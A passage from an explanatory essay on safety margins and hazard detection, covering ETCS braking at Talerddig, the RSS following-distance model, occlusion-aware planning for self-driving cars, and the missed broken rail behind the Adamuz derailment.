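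In the October 2024 collision near Talerddig, the ETCS computer commanded full service braking and then the emergency brake, but the train still did not stop. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) reports no defect in the brakes or in the system that limits wheel slide. Yet in the passing loop the train slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 metres per second squared, when full service braking would normally give about 0.88. At those lower rates, a train travelling at 80 km/h needs 630 to 850 metres to stop, instead of about 280.

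On level track, a train braking through its wheels cannot decelerate faster than the coefficient of friction multiplied by 9.81 m/s², so braking at 0.88 m/s² requires a coefficient of about 0.09. British industry guidance gives a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.09 for a typical damp autumn morning. Trains like the one at Talerddig therefore need to drop sand on the rails to brake normally then. That train's automatic sander did not work, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver did not use the emergency sander. Investigators concluded from tests that working sanders would have prevented the accident.

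Beyond the loop, the line ran steeply downhill and the grip was exceptionally low. The train did not slow at all on that stretch, even with its brakes on. The stopping distance $v^2/(2a)$ grows without limit as the deceleration $a$ approaches zero, so no distance allowed for stopping there would have been long enough.

ETCS can allow for a slippery section by capping the deceleration the computer assumes there. But the default caps in the European Union Agency for Railways handbook are 1.0 and 0.7 metres per second squared, depending on the type of train. Even the lower cap is about twice the deceleration the Talerddig train achieved.

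### Following a vehicle that may brake

A train's computer calculates the braking needed to stop at a fixed point, but a car usually follows another moving car. The car in front also needs some distance to stop, so the gap between them can be shorter than the rear car's full stopping distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) worked out how much shorter it can be. They developed their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology.

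Suppose the front car brakes as hard as $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may even accelerate at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch. Call the rear car's speed $v_r$ and the front car's speed $v_f$, and let $u = v_r + \rho\, a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ be the highest speed the rear car can reach while reacting. The rear car then needs at most $D_r$ to stop, and the front car at least $D_f$:

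$$D_r = \frac{v_r + u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}$$

The rear car covers the first part of $D_r$ while reacting and the second part while braking. The smallest safe gap is $D_r - D_f$, or zero if the front car needs more distance to stop.

The paper leaves the parameter values open, so this example uses plausible ones. Both cars travel at 100 km/h, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. The rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, and then brakes at 5. The safe gap is then about 49 metres. If the front car can brake at 10, the rear car needs 58 metres, and following at 49 metres it could hit the front car at about 35 km/h.

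The safety proof works by induction. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at the required rate, after its response time, until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Once stopped, it may not start again while the gap is unsafe. A car that begins at a safe gap and follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the same rule in a theorem prover, software that checks each logical step. This makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but it cannot establish how hard the car in front will brake.

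Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The rear car cannot determine the front car's exact braking power, and if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer holds and an accident might happen. A front car that hits a wall also stops in a much shorter distance than it could by braking. The formula further assumes that the front car does not reverse, and that the gap and both speeds are known. The paper handles sensing errors in a separate model, whereas ETCS includes an allowance for them in the braking distance.

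Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye could have removed the assumption about the front car by letting $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ go to infinity, which treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still. Block signalling does the same for trains, since it ignores the distance the train ahead would need to stop. In the example above, the safe gap would grow from 49 to 97 metres. Assuming cars 4.5 metres long, lane capacity would fall from about 1,880 cars an hour to just under 1,000. The researchers reject this option because it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic", and they want regulators to set reasonable values for the parameters.

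*Vision Zero* (2019) extends the method to cars with human drivers using a system that brakes preventively. Its safety guarantee holds only when everyone on the road complies with the model.

### What a longer margin costs

On a railway, a longer margin means fewer trains. At a steady speed, a train takes $\tau + v/(2a)$ seconds to cover its own stopping distance. For the simple train at the start of this section, that is about 10 seconds at 40 km/h and 42 seconds at 200 km/h. The line ahead has to stay clear for that time.

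Under ETCS, the distance that must be clear begins where the driver would first see the invitation to brake. The gap between trains must also include a block section, the length of the train in front, and time for the signalling to react. For the agency's three-coach train, with 1-kilometre blocks and no signalling delay, the gap is about 72 seconds, or 50 trains an hour. With the cruder description of the brakes, it is about 80 seconds, or 45 trains an hour, so better brake data would allow five more trains an hour without making any stop less safe.

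Even these figures assume that drivers follow the recommended braking curve. In a thesis on Dutch train drivers, Saoulidis (2025) reports that they depart from it, which makes capacity expectations unrealistic.

Trimming a safety margin is cheaper than building more track. An infrastructure manager can do this by choosing a lower confidence level or giving less weight to wet rails. For trains whose braking performance is given to ETCS only as a percentage, the manager sets general correction factors, which the European Railway Agency says let managers "tweak" the braking curves to fit the existing signalling. The agency lists this as a disadvantage because nobody has quantified how reliable the resulting curve is, and this may vary from one type of train to another.

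ETCS is also arguably stricter than it needs to be. According to *ETCS Braking curves*, by the Czech signalling company AŽD, the computer can intervene against a train that is already slowing steadily and would stop about 30 metres before its target. AŽD wants the calculation to account for braking already under way. It argues that this would raise capacity and probably improve safety, since drivers would have less need for procedures that relax ETCS supervision near a stopping point. The safety argument is serious, because a margin that gets in the way of normal work encourages people to bypass it. But a train that is braking well may lose its grip a moment later. The newest ETCS specification keeps the stricter calculation.

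Railways often keep an overlap, a stretch of clear track beyond the stopping point, in case a train overruns. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the line through Talerddig had short overlaps and no detailed assessment of overrun risk, because ETCS supervision was meant to prevent overruns. But that supervision assumed normal grip. Network Rail wrote in a 2010 document that allowing for every level of grip would make the system "overly conservative in normal operation", and that drivers would have to adapt when grip was very low.

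The supervision therefore depended on grip, which on a slippery morning depended on the sanders. Investigators found no evidence that any of the organisations directly involved had recognised how much more the sanders now mattered. They called this a possible underlying factor and recommended that Network Rail review the assumptions behind its simple assessments of overrun risk.

The train was still travelling at about 39 km/h when it hit the other train, 1,080 metres past where it should have stopped, so a somewhat longer overlap would probably not have prevented the collision. The stopping margin also depended on the automatic sander, which could fail without anyone on the train knowing because nothing in the cab showed whether it was delivering sand.

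## How should a vehicle treat space it cannot see?

Suppose a van is parked at the kerb and a pedestrian may step out from behind it, 15 metres ahead of a car. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of about 39 km/h. This limit falls as the car approaches, to about 19 km/h at 5 metres and under 6 km/h at 1 metre. A car that followed the formula alone would almost stop beside every parked van.

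The formula is too strict here because it treats the pedestrian as already standing in the car's path. A pedestrian who steps out still has to cross the gap between the van and that path. If the gap is $g$ metres wide and the pedestrian moves at no more than $w$ metres per second, this takes at least $g/w$ seconds. A car travelling at a steady speed $v$ can get its front past the pedestrian in that time if it is within $vg/w$ metres. If it is farther away, it needs enough room to stop. Every distance is covered by one or the other if

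$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le \frac{vg}{w}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad v \le 2a\left(\frac{g}{w} - \tau\right)$$

For the same brakes and reaction time, the highest steady speeds are:

| Gap between van and car's path | Pedestrian at up to 1.5 m/s | Up to 2 m/s | Up to 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 km/h | none | none |
| 2 m | 36 km/h | 22 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 3 m | 65 km/h | 43 km/h | 22 km/h |

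"None" means that no steady speed is safe, however low. Even at the speeds shown, someone could run into the side of the car. The answer depends heavily on the gap and on how fast the designer thinks a hidden person might move.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, by Truls Nyberg, Anna Gautier and Jana Tumova, lists three collisions with hidden road users that Waymo reported to NHTSA in 2023 and 2024. A city bus had hidden a car, a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist, and a stopped SUV had hidden a vehicle turning left. The reports mention only minor injuries and don't assign blame.

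### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planners extend the van calculation to roads and obstacles of any shape. They rely on reachable sets. A reachable set is all the positions something could occupy by a given time under stated limits on its motion. The method goes like this:

1. Mark the occluded area, meaning everything that an object blocks from the sensors' view.
2. Assume that road users are hiding in it. Those at its edge matter most, because they can reach the car's path soonest.
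3. Compute their reachable sets for each moment of the next few seconds.
4. Accept a plan only if the car could follow its first part and then escape, usually by braking to a stop, without entering a reachable set.
5. If no plan passes, carry out the escape that passed in the previous planning cycle.

Nobody knows where a hidden road user is or how fast it is moving, so Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, gave each one a range of possible starting states. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, use a simpler description with a single speed limit. If $O$ is the occluded area, $\bar v$ the highest speed of anything inside it, and $r$ an allowance for the size of the robot and the obstacle and for measurement error, the region to avoid $s$ seconds from now is

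$$H(s) = O \oplus B(\bar v s + r)$$

The symbol $\oplus B(\cdot)$ expands an area outwards in every direction by the distance in brackets. With a speed limit of 2 m/s and an allowance of 0.5 metres, the region extends 1.5 metres beyond the van's edge after half a second and 2.5 metres after one second. Kim and colleagues put a filter between the robot's ordinary controller and its motors. The filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping a backup manoeuvre clear of the growing region. It therefore slows the robot before anything appears. This matters because a hidden vehicle may be impossible to avoid by the time it comes into view.

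The guarantee follows from steps 4 and 5. If the car starts with a safe escape and keeps each one until it has verified the next, it always has one. This holds as long as the reachable sets are large enough, the sensors correctly detect everything in view, and the car brakes as the planner expects.

The guarantee fails if a hidden road user exceeds the assumed limits. For example, a car might pass the van at 22 km/h with a 2-metre gap because its designers assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s. A child who runs out at 3 m/s reaches the car's path in 0.67 seconds. If the car is just over 4 metres away when the child appears, it can neither pass first nor stop, and it hits the child at about 18 km/h. A car doing 39 km/h could hit the same child at about 35 km/h, so the lower speed still roughly halves the worst impact speed. Assuming 3 m/s would have covered this child, but the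 car would have had to pass the van at 7 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that without assumptions about hidden objects, a car would have to drive far too defensively, because a hidden car could always be approaching fast enough to make pulling out unsafe. Their model therefore sets a maximum reasonable speed and doesn't require the car to allow for anyone exceeding it. That helps settle who was responsible for a collision, but the car could still collide with someone driving faster. Nyberg and colleagues likewise limit their safety guarantee to hidden road users who obey traffic rules. In their simulation of a hill crest, other vehicles never travel backwards or towards the car, so the guarantee doesn't cover a wrong-way driver coming over the top.

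### Remembering what was empty

A planner that remembers what the car saw earlier can rule out people in some hidden space, because they can move only so far in the time since. Without that memory, it has to treat every hidden spot as possibly occupied, even one the car saw was empty a second ago. Suppose a car sees 20 metres of empty pavement, and then a lorry blocks its view for two seconds. If pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s and no doorway opens onto that stretch, they can have reached only the 4 metres at either end, so the middle 12 metres must still be empty.

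The update is simple to write down. Let $H_k$ be the set of places where somebody could be hidden at step $k$, $\mathcal{R}(H_k)$ everything they could reach by the next step, and $F_{k+1}$ the space that the car then sees to be free. The new hidden set is

$$H_{k+1} = \mathcal{R}(H_k) \setminus F_{k+1}$$

*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) applies this rule to a grid of cells, rounding each reachable set outwards to whole cells so that the set includes every possible position.

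A car can rule out some hidden road users by remembering what it saw earlier, but how much this helps depends on the street. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) tested this in eight scenes from a Waymo dataset by placing thousands of hypothetical vehicles and pedestrians in the areas the car could not see. It then traced each one's motion backwards and discarded any that would have been in space the car had seen was free. Checking 20 earlier frames instead of one reduced the average number of hypothetical vehicles by 18% and of pedestrians by 22%. Pedestrians are easier to rule out because they can't have come from far away. The reduction ranged from about 5% to 35% across the scenes and was smallest where the same area had stayed hidden throughout. These percentages are reductions in hypotheses, so they don't show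 how much faster a car could drive.

A learned planner may have no such memory. In one example in *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026), the planner SparseDrive stopped accounting for a road user once another vehicle had completely hidden it, then planned a path across the route the road user went on to take. The BeyondSight system kept a hypothesis about the hidden road user and left more room. The Tempe car made a related mistake while Herzberg was in plain view, ignoring her tracking history each time it reclassified her.

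Memory also preserves errors. If the sensors miss a pedestrian on the pavement, the planner will keep treating the middle of the pavement as empty after the lorry has blocked the view. Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception of everything in the line of sight. They suggest that future planners could shrink the area that counts as visible by a small margin.

### One first move, several branches

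When a car approaches a blind crest, its sensors can't yet detect whether the road beyond is clear, but they soon will. A single fixed plan has to suit both cases, so it must either brake for a vehicle that may not be there or ignore the possibility of one. Contingency planning avoids this choice by working out one shared first move, then a separate branch for each thing the car may detect next. The car commits only to the shared move, which must leave every branch possible.

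Nyberg and colleagues build a tree of such moves and keep only those that pass two tests. A move passes the "hope" test if it avoids the traffic in view, assuming that this traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from hidden space. It passes the "prepare" test if the car could still escape afterwards, whatever any visible or hidden road user does within the stated limits. From the moves that pass both tests, the planner picks the sequence that would best keep the drive smooth and close to the desired speed if nobody emerges.

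In their hill-crest simulation the car starts at 14 m/s and wants to reach 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. Its view shortens from 50 metres to 15 as it nears the crest. With braking of 5 metres per second squared and a 0.2-second planning cycle, it needs 25.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s, so by the time it can see only 15 metres it must be down to about 41 km/h. Besides the version that ignores hidden traffic and cannot stop in time, the researchers tested two that allow for it:

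- One added a filter that checked each plan against possible hidden vehicles. It drove normally for about two seconds, then braked hard whether or not anything was there. It could stop just in time. When the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again.
- The other was the full contingency planner. It slowed down early, needed no emergency braking on the clear road, and could also stop for a stationary vehicle.

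Both were safe in this test, so the benefit of branching was a smoother drive. The paper reports speed curves for one simulated lane, but it doesn't report trip times or include a comparison with another research group's planner.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. Its planner computes an exploration trajectory that makes better progress and, at the same time, a more cautious fallback. Both extend four seconds ahead and share the first half-second, so the next command is the same whichever one the car later follows. The test used a simulated junction with ten other vehicles, some hidden by buildings or traffic.

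| Planner | Collision | Time to cross | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planner | No | 12.5 s | 1.64 m/s |
| Control-Tree, an earlier branching planner | No | 16.4 s | almost 0 |
| ST-RHC, a predictive controller | No | 17.9 s | 0 |
| Contingency planner without its allowance for hidden vehicles | Yes | – | – |

The planner computed a plan in about 24 milliseconds on average, compared with 261 for Control-Tree and 43 for ST-RHC. It also steered a one-tenth-scale robot through a model junction, but an external camera system supplied the positions of the robot and the obstacles, so this did not test the robot's own sensing.

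The faster crossing came from both branching and the way Zheng and colleagues limit risk. They set the car's speed limits from a risk score that treats a hidden vehicle as equally likely to be at any position in the hidden stretch of lane and to have any speed up to 10 m/s. They allow the exploration trajectory a higher risk threshold than the fallback, whereas a strict worst-case planner has no such threshold to adjust. Zheng and colleagues also assume that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, which they say limits the method's use around pedestrians.

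### When caution becomes paralysis

Worst-case planning can sometimes paralyse the car, as its critics say. In the table for the parked van, no speed meets the condition when the gap is 1 metre and the pedestrian might move at 2 m/s. Creeping past at 1 m/s helps in practice, because the stretch where the car can neither stop nor pass ahead of the pedestrian is then only about 8 centimetres long. But no driver could pass a whole street of parked cars at that speed.

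The same calculation applies to the robotaxi in Santa Monica, which was travelling at 17 mph beside the queue. With the brakes and reaction time of the van example, a car at that speed is safe only if a hidden child needs at least 1.1 seconds to reach its path. For a child running at 3 m/s, that requires a gap of about 3.4 metres. If the gap were 1.5 metres, no speed would be safe in the strict sense.

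Moving sideways can do more than slowing down. If the road is wide enough for the car to leave 2 metres beside the van instead of 1, it can pass at 22 km/h, whereas no speed was safe at 1 metre. Simulations also suggest that a car that allows for hidden traffic does not usually get stuck. The planner that Orzechowski and colleagues built avoided every collision in three junction scenarios and, they report, still moved through traffic fast enough. In six of their eight scenes, Tan and colleagues found a hidden vehicle that would have hit a car following its original plan. In all six, the car could avoid it by replanning, with some loss of progress or comfort. Their search covered a limited number of possibilities, so it could have missed a worse case.

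Some of the excess caution comes from crude assumptions. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, describe an earlier method that assumes something may emerge at top speed at any moment. They instead treat the encounter as a game of pursuit, in which the car's plan accounts for its ability to react once it detects the other road user. Zheng and colleagues object that this handles only one hidden road user at a time.

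### Weighing how likely a hidden person is

When strict safety would require the car to stop, the alternative is to accept some risk. Probabilistic methods estimate how likely it is that someone is behind a van and about to step out, as well as where that person could go. The car can then drive faster past a truck on an empty industrial road than past the same truck outside a school.

Estimating whether something is hidden requires a starting probability, which designers sometimes choose for convenience. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) infers hidden objects partly from the behaviour of other drivers. For example, a car that stops for no visible reason may have stopped for someone out of view. The method starts with a low probability that a hidden vehicle is present, because a higher one could make the autonomous vehicle too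 cautious. The paper doesn't support this choice with a count of how often hidden vehicles are present.

*I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) draws the contrast sharply: reachable sets can prove a plan safe but may disrupt traffic, while probabilistic methods don't allow safety guarantees. That is now too strong. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, prove a limit on the probability of a collision. The designer chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the controller keeps the probability of staying safe, $\Psi$, at or above $1-\epsilon$. It does this by choosing an acceleration that satisfies

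$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

In the experiments, $\alpha$ multiplies the bracket by 0.2. $\Psi$ may fall only slowly while it is above the threshold, and must rise if it drops below. The researchers estimated $\Psi$ in advance by simulating many drives from each starting position and speed and counting how many ended without a collision.

The controller was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a truck parked at a junction and pedestrians emerging from behind it at random times. Each entry below gives the share of 50 runs that had no collision and the average travel time.

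| Method | Start 180 m away at 2 m/s | Start 120 m away at 6 m/s | Start 60 m away at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' controller | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes briefly whenever estimated risk is above zero | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| OA-MPC, based on reachable sets | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
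| TransFuser, a learned driver | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
| Cruise control | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

Wang and colleagues call the second method "worst-case control", and in the first column it takes twice as long as the new controller. But it brakes equally hard for any risk, however small, and doesn't calculate reachable sets, so OA-MPC is the fairer comparison. OA-MPC was slower than the new controller in all three settings, which supports the complaint about excessive caution, but it also had more collisions. The pedestrians walked at 1 m/s, the limit OA-MPC assumed, so they didn't break its assumptions. Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to an inaccurate model of how the car moves.

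Fifty runs are too few to establish a high level of safety. One collision in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. Cruise control makes no allowance for hidden pedestrians, yet it had no collisions in the first setting, presumably because the car happened to arrive when no pedestrian was in its path.

The tolerances are also far too loose for a public road. Wang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.1 or 0.05, and even the stricter value would permit one collision in every 20 passes. A tolerance of one in a million would be more realistic, but estimating a probability that small would take millions of simulated drives and a model of pedestrian behaviour that is accurate for very rare events. In these tests, the pedestrians came from the same distribution the controller used for its estimates.

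A worst-case planner needs much less information than a probabilistic one, because it needs only the top speed of anyone who might appear, however rarely they reach it. A probabilistic planner needs data on who appears, where and when, and that pattern can change within the hour. On a school street, a probability averaged over the whole day would be much too low at 8:30 a.m.

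## What if a detector is known to miss a hazard?

On the evening of 18 January 2026, the rear coaches of an Iryo high-speed train from Málaga to Madrid derailed near Adamuz, in Córdoba province, Spain. They ended up across the neighbouring track, where a Renfe train to Huelva hit them at about 200 km/h, and 46 people died. A rail under the Iryo train had broken, probably the evening before, but the track circuit covering that stretch of line never signalled a problem.

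AITAT, the independent authority that now investigates Spanish rail accidents, has reconstructed those hours in a report summarised in Sur in English's *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy*. At 21:47 on 17 January, just after a train had passed, the voltage in the circuit fell from 2.182 to 1.540 volts and stayed there until the derailment. The neighbouring track had no similar drop, which rules out weather or another shared cause. Several trains had impact marks on their wheels. AITAT takes the voltage drop and the marks as evidence that the rail was broken for about 22 hours while 47 trains ran over it. The fastenings hold the broken ends in place at first, but each passing train does more damage. AITAT believes that finding the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment.

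The signalling did eventually react, but to a different hazard. The timeline comes from CIAF (2026), AITAT's predecessor. The derailed coaches probably struck a set of points, and at 19:43:37 the interlocking could no longer confirm the points' position. A second later it turned the Renfe train's signal red, and the train control system applied that train's emergency brake at 216 km/h. The train's recorder stopped six seconds later, presumably at impact, with the speed still at 204 km/h. The train had covered about 350 metres since the brake command and would have needed well over a kilometre to stop.

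### Why the circuit missed the break

A broken rail should interrupt the track circuit and make the section show as "occupied". But the rails of an electric railway also carry current back from the trains' motors, and engineers connect them to return cables and to earth. At Adamuz the signalling current bypassed the break through these connections and reached the receiver.

The detour reduced the voltage by 29%, to 1.540 volts, which was still well above both reported thresholds for "occupied". Adif, the state company that manages the track, puts the threshold at 1 volt, according to Cobos (2026), *Adif defiende que detectó "una caída de tensión"*. The Civil Guard, the police force investigating for the court, puts it at 0.78 volts, according to Ara's *The Adamuz track broke 22 hours before the accident*.

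The break was in the outer rail of a track. OKDIARIO's *47 trenes circularon durante 22 horas por el carril ya roto* reports that the line's original circuits could detect a break in each track's inner rail, but not reliably in the outer rail, because of its connections to a cable.

Adif's maintenance support system logged the voltage drop but sends no live alerts, so staff consulted the log only after the event. In *Railway track broke day before train accident that killed 46*, Blasco and Blackburn (2026) quote the Civil Guard's explanation that the signalling system "was not configured" to raise an alarm automatically, because such an alarm would have been unreliable.

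### What a "clear" reading was worth

Adif has recorded 44 complete rail breaks on its high-speed network since 2017. Track circuits detected 18 of them, infrastructure staff found 17 and train drivers found the other nine. If the circuits' coverage is 18/44, or 41%, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, a "clear" reading multiplies the odds of a broken rail by 26/44, or 0.59, according to the formula for silence. That reading would lower a risk of 1 in 1,000 only to about 1 in 1,700, whereas with 90% coverage it would lower the risk to about 1 in 10,000.

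More "clear" readings would not have helped much, because the current was taking the same detour all night. If the reading before the first train missed the break, the readings before the next 46 would miss it too. Treating all 47 readings as independent would have made the odds of a broken rail seem to fall by a factor of about 55 billion.

The 41% is also only a rough estimate of coverage. With 44 cases, the true share could plausibly be between 28% and 56%. The figure combines lines and rails with very different wiring. If half the breaks were in outer rails and the circuits missed all of those, coverage would be 82% for inner rails and zero for outer ones. A "clear" reading would then have been no evidence about the rail that broke at Adamuz. Coverage also means detection in time, but the count records how each break was found, not how many trains had already run over it.

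Drivers are also a weak detector, having found only nine of the 44 breaks. In April, Adif's president, Luis Pedro Marco de la Peña, said he doubted that the rail was already broken because 19 drivers and an exploratory train had passed after the voltage drop and found nothing, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Adif cuestiona el informe de la Guardia Civil* (2026). This is weak evidence, given how few breaks drivers had found. Ara also reports that one of the 19 did feel a jolt on the right-hand side, where the rail broke.

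### How the gap stayed open

Engineers had known about the problem since the line was designed. AITAT found that the original documents, from before the line opened in 1992, link the ability to detect breaks to the electrical layout and list options for improving detection. The builders adopted none of these options. *La Guardia Civil señala que Adif sabía desde 1992* (Alba, 2026) reports the Civil Guard's conclusion that Adif had known about the problem since 1992. Adif has existed only since 2005, so it would have inherited the problem from its predecessor, Renfe.

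Adif had its next opportunity to close the gap when it replaced the circuits. A test in 2018 confirmed that the new equipment, with the existing installation, did not meet the requirement to detect breaks. It still received final approval in March 2020. OKDIARIO's *El plan de la obra de Adamuz que validó Adif* reports that the contractor, Thales, repeated the warning in its works plan. Thales wrote that on the earthed rail, with connections less than about 1.5 kilometres apart, the circuits could detect breaks only within certain limits.

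In 2024 the project's risk documents rated the failure to detect broken rails "catastrophic" in severity, "occasional" in frequency and "intolerable" overall. But the project was not required to detect breaks, so reducing the risk was outside its scope, and the register listed the hazard as "cancelled". The new circuits were installed that year with the same gap in detection.

Cancelling a hazard in a project's register can be legitimate if another part of the organisation takes it over. In its safety management system, Adif's high-speed subsidiary treated the risk as mitigated by track inspections, monitoring and testing. AITAT calls these measures necessary but insufficient. They are meant to find defects that might lead to a break, but a rail can break without a detectable defect or after an inspection has missed one. The project left the risk to others, whose measures did not address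 a rail that had already broken. AITAT found "no evidence of integrated risk management" across the systems involved.

Adif replies that the circuit is only for locating trains and was never a rail-break detector. The company says a drop of 0.7 volts can have several causes, and its president adds that rails have often broken without any drop. In Ara's *The president of Adif casts doubt on the Civil Guard's report* (2026), he also says that no system exists for detecting broken rails in real time.

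He is right that nobody could have been certain of a break from the voltage alone. But the 18 breaks that track circuits did detect seem to contradict his last claim. According to the Civil Guard, Adif's own specifications also call for a system designed to detect fractures, although Adif didn't require this on the Madrid–Seville line. If the circuit was not a break detector, the line had none, which makes the risk assessment look worse.

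On 28 October 2026 AITAT recommended measures to detect complete breaks on high-speed lines before the next train passes. It made the recommendation before determining why the rail broke and without waiting for its final report, due in November. RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía* (2026) reports that court-appointed experts have since named a badly made weld as one of the most probable causes.

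### Fort Totten

A track circuit on the Washington Metro failed to detect a stopped train before the collision near Fort Totten station that killed nine people on 22 June 2009. The NTSB's 2010 report traces the failure to a spurious signal in the track-circuit equipment. The signal resembled the one that normally arrives through the rails of an empty section, so the receiver reported "clear" while the train stood there. Earlier trains had also gone undetected in the same section, but they had rolled through it without stopping.

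In both accidents, as at Clapham Junction in 1988, current reached the receiving equipment by a route its designers had not intended. A track circuit is fail-safe only against a loss of current, so it did not protect against this.

Washington's Metro had already had a warning in 2005, when trains came close to colliding near Rosslyn station after a track circuit failed to detect one of them. Metro's engineers then developed a better test for such faults, but Metro never made it standard across the system. The NTSB concluded that the test could have identified the faulty circuit at Fort Totten. Metro therefore had a way to find such faults that it did not use systemwide, whereas Adif had a written record of a gap but had not found a way to close it.

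The control centre was also receiving thousands of track-circuit alarms a week, and controllers routinely dismissed them. This is a serious problem with trying to fix Adamuz just by adding an alarm.

### What an operator can do about a blind spot

The most direct remedy is to add another detector. Its value depends on how many of the breaks missed by the first detector it catches, so its average coverage can be misleading. If a new device caught 90% of the breaks that Adif's track circuits miss, combined coverage would rise from 41% to 94%, but it might add almost nothing if it relied on the same current in the same rails. AITAT leaves the choice of technology open and asks for an assessment of what exists and what could be developed. Engineers could also change the wiring, but the connections that let the current bypass the break also carry the return current and keep the rails at a safe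 voltage.

Adif could more cheaply use the voltage readings it already collects. It could keep the current threshold for "occupied" and add a separate alert for smaller drops. The Civil Guard says that a sustained drop like the one at Adamuz has appeared in six out of ten breaks since 2020, and that Adif had no procedure for reviewing the data. That figure is consistent with the president's remark that some breaks cause no drop.

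The value of such an alert depends on how often it gives false alarms, and nobody has published that rate. The high-speed network has four or five breaks a year, so an alert that caught 60% of them would find two or three. If it gave one false alarm a week, about one alert in 20 would be a real break. If it gave ten a day, about one in 1,350 would be real, and controllers would probably soon treat the alerts as controllers in Washington treated theirs.

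To keep the number of alerts down, the system could require the pattern seen at Adamuz, where the drop came immediately after a train, lasted for hours and had no counterpart on the neighbouring track. The alert wouldn't need to be reliable enough to justify closing the line, because even a one-in-20 chance of a broken rail is ample reason to run the next train slowly through that section and send someone to look. The section at Adamuz was 756 metres long, so the precaution would have delayed that train by a few minutes. The unreliability that the Civil Guard cites is therefore a good argument against an automatic red signal, but a much weaker one against alerting a person.

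Inspecting more often shortens the time a break goes unnoticed, but that time still averages half the interval between inspections. With daily inspections it would be about 12 hours, long enough for about 25 trains to pass over the break at the Adamuz rate. The actual interval was far longer. *Actuaciones en el entorno ferroviario de Adamuz* (2026), a set of slides about work on the line, lists a minimum of two track geometry checks a year, with the last one on 13 October 2025.

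Inspections can still prevent a break if someone acts on the results. The court's experts say inspectors found a dip in the track at the site in September 2025. Maintenance crews corrected it, but it returned in October and had grown by November, and nobody checked it again before the accident. The record of ultrasonic tests, which look for cracks inside the metal, is unclear. Adif says the last test of the weld was in June 2025, during construction, but the Civil Guard found no documents proving that the compulsory test took place. Jackson, in *Railway Gazette International*, cites Adif documents that date ultrasonic testing of the section to 10 November.

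Lower speeds help even when nobody has found the break, because a slower train puts less force on a damaged rail and a derailment at lower speed does less harm. Diari Catalunya's *Adif limits AVE speed to 160 km/h on Madrid-Barcelona line section* reports that, two days after the accident, Adif limited trains to 160 km/h on 187 kilometres of the line following reports of bumps. That stretch takes about 70 minutes at 160 km/h, compared with 37 minutes at 300 km/h. An operator can accept this delay for a few weeks, but if it kept the limit permanently because of breaks that happen four or five times a year, it would lose much of the benefit of a high-speed line. Lower speeds also don't guarantee safety, since the Iryo train derailed at only about 205 km/h.

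The remaining choice is to accept the risk openly. That can be reasonable, because no railway can remove every hazard, and until the derailment most of the breaks that the circuits missed had presumably ended with a repair. But the railway would have had to acknowledge, in some form, that two or three rails a year would break without the circuits detecting them, that trains would keep running over them at full speed until a person noticed, and that a derailment could kill dozens of people. A named manager would have had to sign that statement and review it when the figures changed. Before signing, the manager would very likely have asked for at least an alert on the voltage log.

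Marking the hazard "cancelled" did not require this, because the status meant only that the project had finished with the hazard. AITAT's recommendation is addressed to the state rail safety agency and makes Adif's high-speed subsidiary responsible for carrying it out, so a specific organisation is now responsible for the gap.

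## What should happen when monitoring fails during operation?

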